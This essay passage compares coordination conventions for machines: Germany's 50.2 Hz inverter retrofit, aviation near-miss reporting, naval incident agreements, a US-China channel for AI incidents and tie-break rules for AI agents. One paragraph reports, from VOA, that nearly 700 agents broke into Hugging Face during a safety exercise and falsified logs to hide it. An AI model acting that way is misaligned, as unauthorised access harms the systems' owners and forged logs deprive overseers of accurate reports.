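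Germany acted fairly quickly once engineers had measured the danger. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from the country's grid-technology body, estimated that refitting solar systems would cost €65 million to €175 million. *Retrofitting of PV systems to solve 50.2 Hz problem planned* (2011) reports that about 315,000 systems needed refitting, so the cost would be roughly €210 to €560 each. An ordinance that took effect on 26 July 2012 gave local grid operators three years to do the work at their own expense and required the panels' owners to cooperate.

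pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that a batch of 90,000 medium-sized systems missed its May deadline because so many grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to take part. The grid operators' page on the *System Stability Regulation* notes that technicians also had trouble looking up the new settings for some inverters, because the name on the display differed from the one on the official list. According to pv Europe, the refit eventually covered every system above 10 kilowatts from before 2012.

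The rule never caused a blackout, but nobody can prove that the refit prevented one, because such high frequencies are very rare. In November 2006, the European grid split into three parts after a line in Germany went out of service, and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose well above 50.2 Hz, but there was much less solar power then. Germany therefore had a warning of sorts, and it acted on a calculation before a disaster of this kind happened. Maslo and Kasembe (2018), in *Mitigation Measures for Photovoltaics Retrofit*, later simulated the threat across continental Europe and studied how it depended on demand and on the grid's inertia, which slows changes in frequency.

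### What the two governments had

In both countries, an authority that could bind everyone set a date, and somebody had to pay. Germany could also calculate the danger by comparing the power that might be lost with the reserve. The table compares these cases with some machines that still lack a settled convention.

| Case | Authority | Deadline | Can anyone calculate the hazard? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
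| Sweden's drivers | Parliament | 3 September 1967 | Partly | Public bodies and vehicle owners |
| German inverters | Federal government | Three years from July 2012 | Yes | Grid operators |
| US delivery drones | FAA | December 2026, for the rule itself | Partly | In dispute |
| Manoeuvring satellites | None | None | Partly, where operators share plans | Mostly SpaceX, by dodging |
| Rival robotaxis in the US | Several levels of government | None | No, since nobody publishes meetings | Each company |

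Robotaxi companies lack most of what Germany had, but their problem is easier to fix. They can give their cars a new rule for narrow streets without anyone having to visit 315,000 roofs, as in Germany. They still need a body that can choose the rule and data that would persuade it to act.

### Mandates, licences and standards

A mandate is the surest way past the adoption threshold because it includes operators who would gain by waiting. US airlines had discussed collision-avoidance devices for three decades, but nearly all of them carried TCAS within seven years of the law that required it. However, a mandate spreads mistakes just as widely. The 50.2 Hz threshold was a requirement, and Germany needed a second requirement to undo it.

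Licence conditions can be quicker, since a regulator can change them when it renews a permit. Around Dallas, rival drone companies exchange flight plans because their permission to fly in shared airspace depends on it. A state that licenses robotaxis could require companies to agree on who reverses in a blocked street before letting them operate in the same city. The condition would apply only to machines that need the licence. A private car with automated driving might not need one, and a foreign satellite operator gets its licence from another government.

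Standards bodies are good at writing rules that several companies can use, but a company still needs a reason to use them. ASTM's specification for drone flight plans came into daily use in Dallas because the regulator wanted a way to keep the drones apart. SAE's protocol for negotiating manoeuvres between cars already existed when the three robotaxis blocked one another in Austin, but those cars apparently had no way to communicate with one another. These outcomes suggest that the pressure to adopt a standard matters more than its wording.

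A dominant company can sometimes set a convention by example if other companies benefit from being compatible with it. When one fleet makes up two-thirds of the vehicles, a newcomer that copies its rule is immediately compatible with most other vehicles. Smaller shipping nations had the same reason to accept the Anglo-French rules of 1863. SpaceX has a similar share of the satellites in low orbit and publishes their paths, but other operators gain little by publishing theirs, because Starlink satellites avoid the others even when they don't.

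### Learning from near misses

People in aviation learned the value of shared warnings from a fatal crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach. The crew thought this meant they could descend at once, but controllers expected pilots to stay clear of high ground themselves. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

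The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, only after a disaster. The system collects confidential reports from pilots and controllers and passes on the lessons. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than collisions. If two companies' cars collide once in a million meetings, the companies need about three million meetings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. If the cars have a near miss once in 10,000 meetings, about 30,000 meetings give the same chance of seeing a near miss.

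Autonomous vehicles could make better reports than pilots do, because each vehicle keeps a log and investigators can compare both programs' outputs at the same moment. Suppose each of two cars recorded that it had priority, and one braked in time to avoid a collision. A bystander might have noticed nothing, but investigators could see from the logs that the cars followed incompatible rules. They could also find cases where both cars gave way, which are otherwise caught on video only by luck.

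Companies have reason to underreport near misses, because the company that reports the most looks the most dangerous. Regulators could reduce this problem by defining a near miss with a measurement, such as two vehicles coming within one second of a collision, and having software extract every case from the logs. They would also need companies to publish how often their vehicles meet.

### Testing rivals against each other

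Developers can also test rival systems together before the systems share a street. In their survey of risks from interacting AI systems, Hammond and colleagues call for such tests, observing that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Joint tests can reveal failures that isolated tests miss. For example, agents that played the card game Hanabi almost perfectly with their training partners failed with unfamiliar ones.

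A similar test for robotaxis would put each company's driving program into a simulator with every other company's. The scenarios could include narrow streets, dead ends and four-way stops, and the testers would count standoffs as well as collisions. Ten companies would make 45 pairs to test. If each company updates its software monthly and the testers rerun its nine pairings every time, they would run 1,080 pairings a year, which is manageable in simulation. A neutral laboratory could run sealed copies of the programs and report only the failures, so companies wouldn't have to show one another their code. This secrecy would also make it harder for one company to learn how to force another's cars to yield.

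The internet's early programmers held gatherings they called bake-offs, where each brought a program and tried to make it exchange data with the others. A 1987 memo by the engineer Jon Postel describes the scoring, which gave more points for connecting to somebody else's program than for connecting to one's own. Few programs existed and the specifications were still changing, so testing the programs against one another was the best way to find out whether they were correct.

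Bake-offs helped to make the internet's programs compatible, but they didn't prevent the congestion collapse of 1986. Two computers can resend lost data to each other without trouble, yet congest a link when hundreds of others do the same. The 50.2 Hz rule for inverters had the same kind of fault, so a regulator that required only tests in pairs would have approved it. Such tests find disagreements about who yields, but finding failures of whole populations requires simulations with realistic numbers of machines.

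### Warships and military drones

Rival militaries have less reason than robotaxi operators to trust each other's machines, but the American and Soviet navies set an encouraging precedent. Their warships harassed each other for much of the 1960s, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their navies to follow the ordinary collision regulations, keep clear when watching each other's ships, and use agreed signals. It also banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents.

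Dangerous encounters seem to have become less common after the agreement, but political relations also improved for part of the 1970s, so the agreement's own effect is hard to isolate. It did not stop deliberate clashes. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Soviet government objected to their presence there. As a convention, the agreement could help crews who wanted to avoid an accident, but it could not settle a dispute over who was allowed in those waters.

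In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement of this kind for autonomous military systems. The model is right, but machines would need more exact terms than sailors. The 1972 agreement set no minimum distance for most encounters and left commanders to judge what was safe. Suppose one navy programs its surveillance drones to stay at least 500 metres from a ship, and another programs its escorts to approach anything within 1,000 metres and drive it off. Each rule looks sensible to the navy that wrote it, but a drone between 500 and 1,000 metres from the ship would be obeying its own rule while the escort kept closing on it.

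Cheap drones also weaken the fear that makes captains careful. In the gap game, two machines without a convention collide in about 0.04% of meetings when the payoff for a collision is −100. If losing a drone counts only as −5, each machine goes with a probability of 2/7, and they collide in about 8% of meetings. People may also take greater risks around drones. In March 2023, according to the US military, a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the operators had to bring it down in the water. Nobody died, but the collision still caused a crisis between the two governments.

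The most serious objection to such an agreement is that predictable machines are easy to exploit. A rival that knows a drone boat always turns away at 300 metres can herd the boat wherever it likes. A treaty could limit this by placing duties on both sides, as the rules for surveillance ships did in 1972, and by leaving out targets and weapons. Governments would have to reveal only how their machines keep clear of others, and rivals could learn most of that by watching.

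China and the United States can already discuss this in the regular maritime safety talks they set up in 1998. Those talks did not prevent a 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane, which killed the Chinese pilot. In 2014 the two militaries agreed on rules for encounters at sea, and they later added rules for the air. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that in November 2026 officers reviewed how well both sides had followed these rules.

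The governments also agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that US officials could not agree on how much the memorandum should cover. It also reports that experts complain the existing mechanisms suit only tactical incidents, such as accidental collisions. Those mechanisms are therefore well suited to preventing an accident between two drones. Adding a page on uncrewed craft to rules that officers already review every year would probably be easier than negotiating a new treaty.

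The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a broader agreement between the two presidents. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This might prevent a machine from starting a war on purpose, but it wouldn't help two patrol boats avoid a collision, because a boat changing course isn't a major operation.

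### A channel for AI incidents

In the same September talks, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state-media outlet Sputnik.

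A warning could help after an accident that resembles an attack. If an American company's software agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network by mistake, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government, and an early call could give them a reason to wait before retaliating. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would likely trigger a notice. Such accidents have already happened within one country. VOA mentions nearly 700 agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

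That case also shows a weakness of the channel. A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of, and it may find out late from a company whose own agents concealed what they did. Triolo argues that both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two governments would then need a threshold for when to notify each other, and probably technical staff to handle the notices.

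EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither the US nor China had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next talks.

The two governments need to agree on which incidents warrant a call. If one side calls only about physical damage but the other expects a call about every intrusion, the second will take silence to mean that no intrusion happened, even when one did. The governments could check whether they agree by separately listing which of ten past incidents deserved a call. They could resolve any differences more easily in a meeting than during a crisis.

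### Rules for AI agents online

Software agents that book travel, write code or buy goods increasingly deal with other agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) argues that changing each agent's behaviour is not enough, because agents from many developers will meet. It proposes shared systems outside the agents, comparable to the protocols that secure web pages. These systems would link actions to particular agents or people, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm.

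The obvious first step is to give agents identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes them mainly so that people can tell when an agent is involved and who is responsible for it, but adds that other agents may need to see them too. Each agent needs its own identifier, not just a model name, because two agents from the same release can share the same model fingerprint and version label, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains.

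Two coding agents editing the same file may each detect the clash, withdraw their change and try again one second later. If they are copies of one program, they can clash again every second. With unique identifiers, they could follow the rule "the higher number goes first". TCAS units also use their addresses to break ties, but the unit with the higher address gives way.

National authorities assign TCAS addresses, but *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favours identifiers that software can generate without a central provider. An agent's owner could then generate thousands of identifiers and keep the highest. A fairer rule would combine each agent's identifier with a number for the particular task, scramble the result using a published formula, and give priority to the agent with the higher outcome. An agent that had to register its identifier before it knew the task number couldn't choose a winning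 one, and priority would alternate much as at a traffic light. An owner could still enter many agents for the same task, so somebody would have to limit registrations.

Developers already have protocols that let agents exchange information. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a common way to use tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets them advertise their abilities and hand tasks to one another. Like the radio link between two cars, these protocols can carry a request to go first, but they don't determine who should. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a survey of current systems for communication, identity and governance, finds that the protocols also leave unclear who is legally responsible for what an agent does. The survey proposes its own system to fill that gap, so this finding may be biased, but its distinction between identifying an agent and holding somebody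 liable is sound.

There is little data on adoption. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that more than 36,000 agents had registered on Agentverse, the platform the paper describes, by March 2026. That many agents could form about 648 million pairs, but registration doesn't show how many are active or how often two agents that meet follow the same rules. The paper also cites a forecast that the number of agents will grow more than a hundredfold from 2026 to 2036. A hundredfold increase in agents would increase the number of possible pairs about ten-thousandfold.

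The fastest way to spread a shared rule may be to include it in software people already install, as happened with congestion control. A few developers supply the models and toolkits behind many agents. If three of them each accounted for 30% of agents and shipped the same tie-break by default, both agents would follow it in 81% of random meetings, and few users would have to make a decision.

A default alone would not stop an agent from jumping the queue if its owner gained by it. Websites and other agents could refuse to deal with any agent whose identifier was linked to repeated violations, which would give the owner a reason to obey. But this works only if getting a new identifier requires something like a deposit or a waiting period, since otherwise the owner could just replace the old one.
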